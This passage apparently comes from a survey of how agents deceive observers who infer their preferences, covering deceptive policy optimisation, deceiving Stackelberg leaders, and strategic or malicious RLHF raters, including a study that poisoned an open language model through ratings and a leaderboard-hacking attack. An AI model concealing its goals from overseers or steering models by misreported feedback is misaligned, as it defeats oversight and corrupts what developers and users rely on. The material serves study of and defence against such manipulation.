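An agent may care which wrong conclusion the observer reaches. In *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*, Kim and colleagues define three forms of deception:

- Diversionary deception leads the observer to any wrong goal. The commuter who likes the back road would be satisfied if the app decided that she liked any other road.
- Targeted deception leads it to one particular wrong goal, such as the motorway.
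- Equivocal deception makes a false goal look as likely as the real one, so the app cannot choose between the motorway and the back road.

For each form, they add a term to the agent's usual objective. Let x be the agent's occupancy measure, x\* the honest optimal one and x_target the one that the agent wants to imitate. The terms are

diversionary: + β Σ (x − x\*)²

targeted: − β Σ (x − x_target)²

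equivocal: − β (visits to real goals − visits to false goals)².

Here β sets the weight given to deception and is unrelated to the Boltzmann β. It also limits how much reward the agent can lose by deceiving. In the diversionary case, honest behaviour gets nothing from the added term, and the deceptive policy must score at least as well overall, so it cannot lose more reward than it gains from that term. Because occupancy measures are bounded, the loss is at most proportional to β.

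The test simulated an attack on a network of five computers, of which one or two were real and the others were decoys. The attacker watched all five, inferred their rewards with apprenticeship learning, maximum-entropy IRL or a neural-network version of maximum-entropy IRL, and attacked the one that seemed most important. The table shows 100 attacks on a network with one real computer by the attacker that used the neural-network version.

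| Form of deception | Weight β | Attacks on the real computer | Reward kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99 or 100 | 100% |
| Diversionary | 0.4 | 0 | 98.04% |
| Targeted | 0.02 | 0 | 99.95% |
| Equivocal | 50 | 36 | 99.99% |

Under targeted deception, all 100 attacks hit the chosen decoy. The same weights also misled the other two algorithms, though their estimates fluctuated more under equivocal deception. More emphasis on deception did not always help. With a diversionary weight of 0.9, the attacker found the real computer 42 times in 100, about twice as often as if it had picked one of the five computers at random.

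The loss of reward was small largely because of the decoys. Their rewards were 1% of the real computer's, so they could behave strangely and lose almost nothing. A lone agent has to perform worse in order to deceive, as the agent that always picks B does.

### Observers who expect deception

The attacker in those tests had no warning that the agent might be deceptive. Kim and colleagues leave observers who expect deception to future work, while Chirra and colleagues tested two such observers. Both sort the agent's behaviour into clusters, hoping that some clusters show its real interests and others its decoys. One then runs IRL on a cluster picked at random, and the other on the cluster that the agent visits most. Both did worse than ordinary IRL, which uses all the data.

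Chirra and colleagues take this as a sign that their method is robust and that ordinary IRL is a strong choice for the observer. The evidence for that is thin, since they show results for each observer in only two of the four environments. A deceiver can also make its decoys the most visited places, which defeats one of the methods outright. Neither observer works out what a deceiver would do under each possible reward or has any trusted evidence.

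Even a better-informed observer may be unable to tell from behaviour alone which action is best. Suppose it sees an agent that always picks B. If the agent is honest, B is best. If it is running Max Misinformation, B is good enough but the best action is A or C. The agent's behaviour does not show which, because rewards of (1, 0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9, 1) for A, B and C can both lead it to pick B every time. The observer should guess that B is best unless it considers deception more than twice as likely as honesty. If its only goal is to earn reward, it should copy B even when it is certain of the deception, since B yields 0.9 and a guess between A and C yields 0.5 on average. If the agent is deceptive, one reliable measurement of A's reward would show whether A or C is best.

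A warning alone does not seem to help people much. In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021; not the group that developed Robust Behaviour Cloning) showed 69 people partial routes on a map and asked where each traveller was going. The participants knew that a traveller might be hiding its destination. After a quarter of the route, their guesses were close to chance, and on average they were suspicious even of the honest traveller. The deceptive travellers still misled them after three quarters of the route. The pay was low and did not depend much on accuracy, so people with more at stake might do better.

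Some newer defences look for behaviour that does not fit what the learner expects. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which a sender repeatedly offers a receiver a share of some money, in steps of a tenth, and neither gets anything if the receiver refuses. The receiver uses Bayesian IRL to decide whether the sender is greedy, in which case refusing may bring better offers, or random, in which case it should accept everything. A cunning sender opens with a generous offer, which a greedy one would hardly ever make, and then offers very little. The cunning sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected.

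Bayesian inference fails to detect the deception because a random sender is equally likely to produce any sequence of offers. A stingy sequence is no evidence against randomness if the only alternatives explain the first offer badly. But a random sender has only about a one in 1.6 million chance of making 11 offers in a row of 0.2 or less. The defence checks for such mismatches between expected and observed behaviour. When it finds one, the receiver stops relying on its model and may refuse offers even if this reduces its own reward. This can stop deception from benefiting the sender, even if the receiver doesn't understand it. In the simulations, the defence led to fairer outcomes, although a sender who knows about the check can still take as much as possible without triggering it.

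Observers can also model the deceiver explicitly. In *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), a seller watches which of two fruits a buyer walks to, infers her taste and sets prices. A buyer who foresees this may walk to the fruit she likes less. A seller who anticipates this deception learns to reinterpret her choice or ignore it. Ignoring it protects the seller from being misled, but also discards the information in an honest buyer's choice. A still more sophisticated buyer plans around the sceptical seller, so each defence works only against buyers who reason less deeply than the seller.

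Too much scepticism also hurts an agent. In simulations for *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, overly cautious agents suspected honest partners of tricking them and did worse as a result.

An observer is harder to deceive when it regularly learns the truth. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a neural network watched about half of each of 400 trips and guessed which of five destinations the traveller was heading for. After every trip, it saw the full route and the true destination. Fixed methods of deception soon stopped working. A traveller that adjusted its behaviour after each trip always lagged behind the observer, while one that also anticipated how the observer would learn kept the observer uncertain for longer. But this traveller had the unusual advantage of seeing the observer's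 guess after every trip.

The researchers then added pirates who chased the traveller to wherever the observer expected it to go. Over time, the pirates caught every kind of traveller more often, though the one that anticipated the observer's learning was the hardest to catch. The observer could improve because the end of each trip revealed the traveller's destination. Poachers who want to know how many animals live in each part of a forest don't find out when a patrol ends.

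## A poacher who hides his preferences from a ranger

A ranger can also infer what a poacher wants from where he strikes, so a poacher who knows this may strike elsewhere to mislead her. An agent with an anti-reward aims only to keep its observer wrong about its goal. The poacher can also benefit from the ranger's mistake, because she will plan her patrols around whatever she learns.

Game theorists model this situation as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it and responds. Here the ranger leads by choosing how often to patrol each area. She picks each day's area at random, so the poacher knows the odds but not where she will be. If she knows his payoffs, she can predict his response to any odds and choose the odds that suit her best. If she doesn't, she can try different odds and infer his payoffs from his responses, which is a form of IRL. Gan,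 Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, showed what can go wrong if she assumes that those responses reflect his true payoffs.

### Two areas and two types of poacher

In the example, the ranger patrols one of two areas and the poacher attacks one. The poacher has one of two sets of payoffs, type A or type B, depending on black-market prices for wildlife products, which change over the year. The ranger considers the two types equally likely.

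| Ranger patrols | Poacher attacks | Ranger's payoff | Type A's payoff | Type B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 1 | Area 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Area 1 | Area 2 | −1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Area 2 | Area 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Area 2 | Area 2 | 0.99 | −1 | −1 |

Let x be the share of patrols in area 1. A type A poacher expects

- −x + 3(1 − x) = 3 − 4x from attacking area 1;
- x/3 − (1 − x) = 4x/3 − 1 from attacking area 2.

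The poacher's expected payoffs from the two areas both equal 0 at x = 3/4, where x is the share of patrols in area 1. If x is lower, he attacks area 1, and the ranger expects x − (1 − x) = 2x − 1, which rises with x. She therefore does best to patrol the areas in the proportions (3/4, 1/4), which gives her 1/2. He is then indifferent between the areas, and the usual assumption is that he attacks the one she prefers, since she could make him strictly prefer area 1 by patrolling it very slightly less.

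The same calculation for type B gives patrols of (1/2, 1/2), which earn both players 0. If the poacher always behaved according to his type, the ranger would average 1/4.

The ranger can try to find out his type by patrolling area 1 on three days in five. Type A would normally attack area 1, where he expects 0.6, and type B would attack area 2. But a type A poacher who understands the test can attack area 2 and accept an expected loss of 0.2. The ranger then concludes that he is type B and switches to (1/2, 1/2), which lets him earn 3 − 4 × 1/2 = 1 a day in area 1. By pretending, he gives up 0.8 on the day of the test and gains 1 on every day after it.

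A type B poacher has no reason to pretend, because he would lose 1/2 per day by attacking area 1 under patrols of (3/4, 1/4). The ranger therefore sees type B behaviour all year, and her average falls from 1/4 to 0.

### Removing the reason to pretend

The ranger can fix this by patrolling area 1 slightly more than half the time against a poacher who behaves like type B, which makes him attack area 2 instead of area 1. Her patrol stays close to (1/2, 1/2), and against a real type B her payoff drops only from 0 to about (−1 + 0.99)/2 = −0.005.

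A type A poacher who keeps up the pretence now has to attack area 2 as well. He would earn (1/3 − 1)/2 = −1/3, which is worse than the 0 he gets by behaving honestly, so he stops pretending. The ranger's average becomes

1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × (−0.005) = 0.2475 = 1/4 − 1/400.

| Situation | Ranger's average | Type A's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both types behave honestly | 0.25 | 0 |
| Ranger trusts the test and type A pretends | 0 | 1 |
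| Ranger uses her best single patrol for both types | 0 | 1 |
| Ranger changes how type B breaks the tie | 0.2475 | 0 |

The repair works only if the poacher must keep acting as the type he imitates. If he can stop once the patrols have changed, he can attack area 1 and earn about 1 again. Gan and colleagues leave this case to future work. In their example, the ranger could handle it by continuing to watch him. Because of the slight tilt in her patrols, a real type B never attacks area 1, so a single attack there reveals that he is type A, and she can return to (3/4, 1/4).

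She could also look up the black-market prices, since they determine the poacher's type. The prices would be trusted evidence, but if the repair holds, looking them up would add only 1/400 to her average.

A leader can lose much more by ignoring deception. In another of their games, one type of follower always picks a response that earns the leader 1 if she prepares for it, and the other always picks one that earns her at most a tiny amount, such as 0.001. The first type gets 0.2 by being honest and 0.8 by imitating the second. A trusting leader therefore earns 0.001 from both, while one who prepares for the first type whatever she observes earns 0.5 on average.

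The follower's deception can also help the leader. Consider a prisoner's dilemma where she can commit only to cooperating or defecting. If the follower is honest, she defects because he would exploit her cooperation, and both lose 2. If he acts as though he prefers mutual cooperation, she cooperates and both lose only 1.

### Why a good menu is hard to compute

For each type the poacher might act out, the repaired plan lists the patrols he will face and the response he must give. If poachers never pretended, the ranger could work out each entry separately and quickly. When they can pretend, changing the entry for one type may tempt poachers of other types to imitate that type, so she has to consider all the entries together.

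Gan and colleagues proved that this makes the problem very hard. With N types, no efficient algorithm can guarantee noticeably more than 1/N of the best menu's value unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve (P = NP). The result holds even if the follower has only three actions. The proof starts from a known hard problem, finding the largest group of people in a network with no two connected. It encodes this problem as a choice of which followers to tempt into the same disguise, where the leader cannot tempt two followers who are neighbours in the network.

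A simple method guarantees 1/N of the best possible value, where N is the number of types. For each type, it finds the menu that earns the most from that type alone, then keeps the menu worth the most after weighting by how common its type is. With 20 types, the guarantee is only 5%. For a small, fixed number of types, the leader can compute the best menu exactly in a reasonable time.

Randomising the menu itself can reduce the ranger's loss. In the patrol example, the ranger could make a poacher who acts like type B attack area 1 a quarter of the time and area 2 otherwise. A pretender would then average 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × (−1/3) = 0, so he still gains nothing. The ranger's loss against a real type B falls from 0.005 to 0.00375.

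The gain can be much larger. Gan and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of poacher, in which a fixed menu earns the ranger an average of at most 1/3. Two of the types are tempted to pose as the third, but one benefits only if posing involves attacking area 1, and the other only if it involves attacking area 2. A fixed menu must specify one area, so one of the two always benefits. Choosing the area by coin toss makes posing unprofitable for both and raises the ranger's average to 2/3.

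Randomised menus are also easier to compute if the leader requires that no type gain by pretending to be another, because the problem then becomes a linear program. The best such menu is never worse for her than the best single strategy for all types. If she lets some types pretend when that benefits her more, the problem is as hard as before.

In simulations with random payoffs, trusting the follower usually reduced the leader's payoff only slightly. A lie that benefits the follower often helps the leader too when their interests are only loosely opposed. The loss grew with the number of types, and became clear when some types were much more hostile to the leader than others. Random games are probably a poor guide to poaching, where whatever benefits the follower usually harms the leader.

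### A follower who can invent any preferences

Type A could pretend to be only one other type. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan et al., 2020) lets the follower act as if he had any payoffs he likes. The leader learns these payoffs and then commits to whatever strategy looks best. In the paper's main example, each player has two actions. Each cell gives the leader's payoff, then the follower's, and α is a number between 0 and 1.

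| | Follower plays 1 | Follower plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays 1 | 1, 0 | 0, α |
| Leader plays 2 | 0, 1 | 0, α |

The leader earns something only if both players choose action 1. If she chooses it with probability x, the follower gets 1 − x from action 1 and α from action 2. He therefore chooses action 1 as long as x is at most 1 − α. She sets x = 1 − α, which gives her 1 − α and him α.

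If α is really 0.1, an honest follower gets 0.1 and the leader gets 0.9. If he behaves as though α were 0.99, she has to lower x to 0.01 to keep him playing 1, so he gets 0.99 and she gets 0.01. Birmpas and colleagues have him pretend that α = 1. This could get him the full 1, but the leader would then expect 0 whatever she did and might not choose the commitment he wants.

The most the leader can guarantee herself, whatever the follower does, is her maximin payoff, which is 0 in this game. In general, a follower can lead her to an outcome if and only if it gives her at least that much. The "only if" part is simple, because if the outcome gave her less, she would do better with her safe strategy, however he claimed he would respond to it.

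For the other direction, the poacher could threaten to answer any commitment except the one he wants with whatever hurts the ranger most. She would then have no reason to deviate from the outcome he wants. But his threats might fit no possible set of payoffs, and a careful ranger might notice. Birmpas and colleagues prove that he can always find false payoffs that lead her to the same outcome and explain all his responses.

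He can also find the best lie efficiently. For each of his actions, he solves a linear program that maximises his real payoff while leaving the leader at least her maximin payoff. He then picks the best of these solutions and constructs false payoffs to match. If the leader never has two equally good actions against the same response, he can make his chosen outcome the only one that looks best to her by giving up an arbitrarily small amount of his real payoff.

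In the patrol example, the ranger's maximin payoff is about −0.0025, which she guarantees by patrolling area 1 on 49.9% of days. A type A poacher who could invent any payoffs would earn 1.005, barely more than the 1 he gets by imitating type B. The type B disguise works because its payoffs are almost the exact opposite of the ranger's. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* does not highlight this, but *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) reports more generally that, under mild assumptions, a follower in a security game does best by pretending his payoffs are the exact opposite of the defender's.

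The follower must know the leader's payoffs to compute such a lie. *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2024) shows that this knowledge also lets him manipulate a leader who never tries to infer his preferences. She learns by trial and error which of her actions gives her the highest payoff, and he chooses his responses so that she settles on the action he prefers.

### Learning over many rounds

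A ranger who changes her patrols as soon as she sees a new response lets a poacher benefit quickly from lying. In *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) designed algorithms that react slowly, which delays that benefit. Suppose the type A poacher has a discount factor of 0.9, and the ranger waits D days before acting on her one-day test. His later gains of 1 a day are then worth 10 × 0.9ᴰ to him on the day of the test. If she waits 24 days, this is just below the 0.8 he gives up by pretending, so he does slightly better by being honest.

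This works because the poacher is impatient. If both players value the future equally, the leader may gain nothing by adapting. In the simplest case, a seller repeatedly offers an item to one buyer without knowing what it is worth to him. If she planned to raise the price after a purchase, he could refuse to buy until she lowered it. By a known theorem, she can do no better than offer the best one-off price every time.

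Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, argue that pricing is an exception. They let the leader commit in advance to how she will use each of the follower's responses. Under mild conditions on how random games are generated, the probability that she can gain from learning approaches 1 as the number of follower types grows. In one two-round example, her average payoff is 5 3/8 per round, compared with 5 1/6 for her best fixed strategy. One type of follower gives up a payoff of 1 in the first round by choosing the action that reveals his type, because she has promised him a deal worth 1 more to him in the second.

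Part of that gain comes from the promise and would remain even if she already knew his type. Albert and colleagues' general proof relies on learning alone, and the leader waits until the final round to use what she has learned. Finding the best plan is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to exist. They also assume that the leader knows the possible types and how common each one is.

### Choosing patrols that reveal more

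A ranger may not have a list of possible types. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study how she can learn a poacher's reward without one. They want her to learn enough to plan well, even if she never recovers the exact reward. In their model, the poacher responds to each patrol according to the Boltzmann formula, with η in place of β and his rewards averaged over where the ranger might be.

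They first prove that watching his responses to one fixed patrol may never be enough. Suppose a ranger splits her time equally between two areas and wants to draw the poacher to area 1, where there are few animals. One kind of poacher follows patrols, perhaps because he thinks rangers go where the animals are, and another kind avoids patrols. If she patrols area 1 on a share q of days, area 1 is worth q − 1/2 more than area 2 to the poacher who follows patrols, and 1/2 − q more to the one who avoids them.

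At q = 1/2, both poachers choose each area half the time, so the ranger could not tell them apart even with an infinite log. But the ranger needs opposite plans for the two. With η = 4, if the ranger patrols only area 1, the first poacher goes there 88% of the time and the second only 12%. Patrolling only area 2 has the reverse effect.

The ranger can solve the problem by patrolling only area 1 for a few days. Each attack there then multiplies the odds in favour of the first poacher by e², or about 7.4, so three in a row raise even odds to about 400 to 1.

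Bergerault and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm. It assumes that the poacher's reward is a weighted sum of d known features, such as how many animals an area has and how heavily rangers patrol it. After an initial set of test patrols, it repeats three steps:

1. Estimate the weights that make the responses so far most likely.
2. Choose the patrol whose response should reveal most about the weights that are still uncertain.
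3. Record the poacher's response and add it to the data.

The guarantee concerns how much the ranger loses by planning with the learned reward instead of the true one. After K chosen patrols, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most of the order of

R √(d(dηS + ln(1/δ) + d)) / √K,

leaving out logarithmic factors. R is the ranger's largest possible payoff, and S is a limit on the size of the weights. Halving the loss therefore takes about four times as many patrols. No method can improve on this rate in general, because in some games every method loses at least R√(d/K)/44 on average, provided that d is at least 32 and K at least 4d. The two bounds shrink at the same rate as K grows, but the guarantee is larger by a factor of about √d.

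One weakness of the theory is that the number of initial test patrols it requires grows exponentially with ηS. For the values in the paper's main experiment, the formula gives roughly 100,000 before constants and logarithmic factors. The researchers used either 50 or none and found little difference between the two, so the algorithm seems to work in conditions that the theorem does not cover.

That experiment simulated poaching in Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, using a map based on recorded elephant movements. The ranger chose among 23 patrol schedules and the poacher among 23 places to attack. The simulated poacher preferred places with many animals, but less strongly when rangers covered them well. The researchers ran each method 50 times, with up to 1,600 poacher actions per run.

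For the ranger's original goal, choosing informative patrols worked about as well as the best method that watched responses to a single fixed patrol. But the fixed patrol was already the best one for that goal, so finding it would have required solving the problem beforehand. Choosing patrols did better than using the fixed one when the ranger reused the learned reward for ten other goals, such as protecting particular areas. It also did better than using random patrols. In a separate artificial game where only one of the leader's actions revealed anything, the advantage over random choices grew with the number of uninformative actions.

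### When the follower sees the probes coming

All these results assume that the poacher responds to each test patrol according to his real reward. A type A poacher who recognises a test will not do that. If he follows the Boltzmann formula with a different set of weights, his behaviour still fits the model perfectly. The algorithm then converges to the false weights at the guaranteed rate, and each well-chosen patrol makes the ranger more confident in them.

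Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, measure what happens when a follower can distort his responses to a leader by a limited amount. The leader estimates a single number that describes the follower's preferences, and sets incentives based on the estimate. The follower wants her estimate to differ from the true value, and in one case he wants it to be three times as large. He can shift his actions to influence her, but the squared sizes of his shifts over T rounds can add up to at most C.

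The best total loss the leader can guarantee grows in proportion to

max(ln T, min(C, T)).

With no manipulation, the total loss grows only as ln T, so the average loss per round soon becomes tiny. With a larger manipulation budget, the total loss grows in proportion to the budget. The proof uses the same kind of imitation as the patrol example. If the leader could reliably tell two similar followers apart, one of them could gain by copying the other. A simple averaging rule achieves the best possible rate, even if the leader doesn't know the budget.

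A little manipulation can even help a leader whose method is already biased. In one example, her estimate settles at about 46% of the true value. The follower wants a higher estimate, so a small amount of manipulation moves it closer to the true value and lowers her average loss per round from 0.1461 to 0.1457. When his manipulation budget is about 33 times as large, her loss rises to 0.1546.

The budget C matters most when the follower can keep lying indefinitely. If he can add even a small fixed amount of distortion in every round, C grows in proportion to T, and in the worst case the leader's average loss never falls to zero, however long she watches him.

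## Raters who misreport preferences to steer a model

Language model developers learn what people want from judgements as well as demonstrations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of outputs and say which they prefer. Developers fit a reward model to these comparisons, usually with the same two-option Boltzmann formula as T-REX, and then train a policy to score well under the reward model. They normally assume a rater picks the output she likes better. But a rater who cares how the finished model behaves may instead pick whichever output pushes the model toward the behaviour she wants.

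People already misreport in similar settings. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) mentions weather forecasters who exaggerate the chance of rain to gain influence over a combined forecast, and online workers who lie in screening questions to get better-paid tasks. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a user who can only write prompts and rate the answers could make a small open language model assert false facts and write insecure code, with little effect on its general abilities.

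### What one rater can do

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) models k raters who each judge n fixed pairs of outputs. Each rater's reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and the weights differ between raters. A rater misreports by answering as though she had different weights. The goal is to learn the policy that maximizes social welfare, the average reward across raters. A method is strategyproof if no rater can raise her expected reward, under her true weights, by misreporting, whatever the others report.

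Standard methods fail this test even with unlimited data. Suppose an assistant must recommend one of two routes. Route A scores 0.5 for speed and 0.5 for scenery, while route B scores 0.75 for speed and 0 for scenery. One rater cares only about speed and another only about scenery, each with a weight of 1. If both are honest, A has a total reward of 1 and B has 0.75, so the learner picks A. If the first rater claims to dislike scenery, with a weight of −1, the reported total for A falls to 0.5. The learner then picks B, which raises her reward from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the other rater's from 0.5 to 0. A similar lie works against a method designed to help the worst-off rater.

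Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic rater can make the learned policy almost arbitrarily bad. They use an example like this one. Suppose ten raters each give clarity a weight of 0.1, and an eleventh, who owns a café, gives a weight of 1 to any mention of it. One possible answer scores almost 1 for clarity. The other is unclear and scores only 0.01 for mentioning the café, but its score for length, which no rater cares about, is slightly closer to 1 than the first answer's score for clarity. If the café owner claims to care only about length, the long answer narrowly wins, and the raters' total reward falls from about 1 to 0.01.

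Raters can also exploit methods that pool everyone's comparisons. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a finding by Siththaranjan and colleagues that standard reward learning then behaves like a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another. Suppose three raters rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. A wins by 8 points to 7. If the two who prefer B falsely rank C above A, A drops to 6 points and B wins.

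### The price of a strategyproof method

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method with k raters achieves no more than 1/k of the best possible welfare, however much data it has.

The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. If a voting rule can produce at least three different winners and is strategyproof, meaning no voter can gain by lying, it must be a dictatorship, in which one voter's favourite always wins. The proof turns any election into an RLHF problem by making each candidate a possible output. A rater gets a reward of 1 from her favourite, slightly less from her runner-up and almost nothing from the rest. A strategyproof RLHF method would therefore give a strategyproof voting rule.

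Suppose the rule is a dictatorship with ten raters. The dictator's favourite is output Y and her second choice is X, while the other nine rank X first and Y last. The method picks Y, with an average reward of about 0.1, although X would have earned almost 1. A method that avoids dictatorship by choosing only between two fixed outputs can do just as badly, because the raters may find both nearly worthless. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that the bound also holds for policies that choose at random.

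This is a limit on the worst case. If the raters mostly agree, even a dictatorship loses little.

### Three raters and a median

Restricting the preferences raters can have can remove the incentive to misreport, but not if the learner simply averages their reports. Suppose three raters are choosing how formal a model should be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their ideals are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and each wants the result as close as possible to her own. If all three report honestly, the average is 0.4. If the rater who wants 0.6 reports 1.0 instead, the average rises to about 0.53, which is closer to her ideal.

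If the other raters respond and all three keep adjusting their reports to suit themselves, the reports can settle at 0, 0.2 and 1.0. The average is then back at 0.4, but none of the reports matches what its rater wants, so they would mislead anyone who reused them.

With the median, the rater who wants 0.6 gains nothing from reporting 1.0, because the middle report is still 0.4. She can move the median only by reporting less than 0.4, which takes it further from her ideal. The same reasoning applies to the rater who wants 0.2, and the one who wants 0.4 already has it. With an even number of raters, the median is usually taken as the midpoint of the two middle reports, and misreporting can help. If one rater wants 0 and another reports 1, an honest report gives 0.5, but the first rater can bring the result to 0 by reporting −1.

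### Why more features cause trouble

Points in several dimensions have no natural order, so there is more than one way to define their median. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021), in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, study the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports. A minority of voters cannot move this point anywhere they like, whereas a single voter can do that to an average. But a voter can still benefit from lying, and there is no fixed limit on how many times closer to her ideal she can bring the result. A limit does exist if there are many voters and their reports come independently from a suitably smooth distribution, though it is weaker when opinions are much more polarised on some features than on others.

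Another option is to take the median of each feature separately. If voters prefer results closer to their own ideal and every combination of values is possible, no individual voter can gain by lying, but groups can still gain by colluding. This method can also produce a result nobody wants. If three voters each want to spend a whole budget on a different project, the median for every project is zero.

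Another difficulty arises when the policy has to trade features off against each other. Suppose an app must choose between a fast route with no scenery and a slow, scenic one, and it picks the route whose feature has the higher median weight.

| Rater | Weight on speed | Weight on scenery |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| Cleo | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Median | 0.7 | 0.75 |

The app picks the scenic route, although Ada prefers the fast one. If she raises her reported weight on speed to 0.8, the median weight on speed becomes 0.8 and the app picks the fast route instead, which leaves both Ben and Cleo worse off.

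### A median of estimated rewards

Kleine Buening and colleagues rule out such trade-offs by assuming that the available policies can combine feature values in any way within fixed limits. In the example, this means a route could be both fast and scenic. The best policy then sets each feature to its maximum if its weight is positive and to its minimum if its weight is negative.

Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps:

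1. Find the weights that make each rater's answers most likely.
2. Put a confidence region around each estimate, to allow for limited data.
3. Take one set of weights from each region and find the median for each feature. Repeat this for every possible choice of weights.
4. Pick the policy whose worst result under any of these medians is best.

If the learner knew the reported weights exactly, no rater could gain by lying. Only the sign of each median would matter, and a rater who likes a feature already counts on the positive side, however strongly she says she likes it. With limited data, the confidence regions can include both positive and negative weights, so exaggerating may help her. Her gain is at most on the order of √(d/n) times a factor that is larger when her comparisons reveal little about some policies. She cannot change this factor, because the learner chooses which pairs she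 sees.

The loss in social welfare is at most of the order of

√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

leaving out logarithms and a similar coverage factor. Take 10 features, 100 raters and 1,000 comparisons each. Without the constants, the limit on a rater's gain is 0.1, but the two parts of the welfare bound are 0.32 and 10. Each rater would need to make about a million comparisons to bring the 10 down to 0.32. Performance may be much better than these bounds, but Kleine Buening and colleagues support the method with proofs, not experiments.

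The claim that the policy approaches the best one as raters are added also needs a qualification. The proof assumes that the median weight approaches the average, which is reasonable if preferences are spread symmetrically. But suppose 70% of raters slightly dislike a feature, with a weight of −0.1, and 30% strongly like it, with a weight of 1. The average is 0.23 but the median is −0.1, so however many raters with this mix of opinions are added, the algorithm minimises a feature that it should maximise to increase social welfare.

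### Rewarding accuracy when the truth arrives later

Some questions have a correct answer that the learner can check later. Hao and Duan consider a navigation service that asks users whether a road is congested and afterwards receives data from road sensors. Users want as much weight as possible in future decisions. After each round, the service multiplies a user's weight by

1 − α × (average squared error of her reports),

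where α is a small step size. A user who thinks congestion has a 60% chance expects a squared error of 0.24 if she reports 0.6, and 0.28 if she exaggerates to 0.8. Honesty therefore costs her the least weight.

A cruder rule can reward exaggeration. Suppose the service gives a weight of 1 for an error of up to 0.2, 0.5 for an error of up to 0.5, and 0 for any larger error. The same user then expects a weight of 0.3 if she reports honestly and 0.6 if she reports 0.8.

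Hao and Duan prove that, over T rounds with N users, their method's total squared error exceeds that of the most accurate user by at most 3√(T ln N / 2). For five users, this bound averages 0.12 per round after 500 rounds and 0.012 after 50,000. The median has no such guarantee, because it doesn't shift weight toward the most accurate user over time. In a simulation with five users and 500 rounds, the method gave the most accurate user over 90% of the weight.

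The sensors provide trusted evidence, which is usually missing when raters judge whether an answer is helpful or polite. As one alternative, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to peer-prediction methods, which use payments to encourage honest answers when nobody can immediately check them.

The method also assumes that users want influence for its own sake, but the café owner wants to use hers. With the simulation's settings (α of about 0.05 and 20 questions per round), she loses only about 0.3% of her weight in a round where she is completely wrong about one road and exactly right about everything else.

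### Filtering bad labels without asking why

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, make no assumption about what raters want. They let an attacker alter any fraction ε of the comparisons, as in the corruption model for demonstrations, and limit the damage. To estimate the reward, their method alternates between two steps:

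1. Using the current reward weights, set aside the fraction ε of comparisons that the weights make least likely.
2. Refit the weights to the rest.

The method then looks for a policy that does well despite the remaining uncertainty. If the comparisons cover every feature well, the loss due to corruption grows almost in proportion to ε. Under weaker conditions, the bounds grow with √ε or ε^(1/4), so making corruption 100 times rarer reduces them only by a factor of 10 or about 3, respectively. The tests so far are preliminary simulations in a grid world, and Mandal and colleagues leave language models to future work.

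Filtering can remove sincere minority opinions. Suppose 60 of 100 honest raters prefer one answer and 40 prefer another, which implies a reward gap of ln(60/40), or 0.41. Discarding the least likely 10% of votes removes ten honest votes for the less popular answer and raises the gap to ln(60/30), or 0.69.

A filter also cannot distinguish a rater who sincerely wants 1.0 from one who wants 0.6 and reports 1.0, because both give the same answer. Using the median makes this distinction unnecessary because it removes the reason to exaggerate. Incentives can work even if every rater is strategic, whereas a bound that assumes a small share of bad labels does not apply if all the labels are false.

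Neither approach deals with raters who report their preferences honestly but choose which comparisons to make. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) considers public leaderboards that rank language models by people's votes. A manipulator can write prompts only in the language in which a favoured model does best, and then vote honestly. The attack adds as many as 10,000 votes, or about 10% of the data set. Kleine Buening and colleagues rule out this tactic by fixing which pairs each rater sees.

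Incentives may not deter a rater who wants to harm other users, because she may accept a smaller payment, less influence or a worse result for herself to do so. The welfare guarantee for the median of estimated rewards does not cover her, because it assumes that raters either tell the truth or follow a strategy that is always at least as good for themselves. If she honestly reports a preference for harmful answers, the method counts it like any other preference. The guarantee of Mandal and colleagues covers her labels whatever her motive, as long as they make up no more than the assumed share of the data.

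## Language models trained on another agent's outputs

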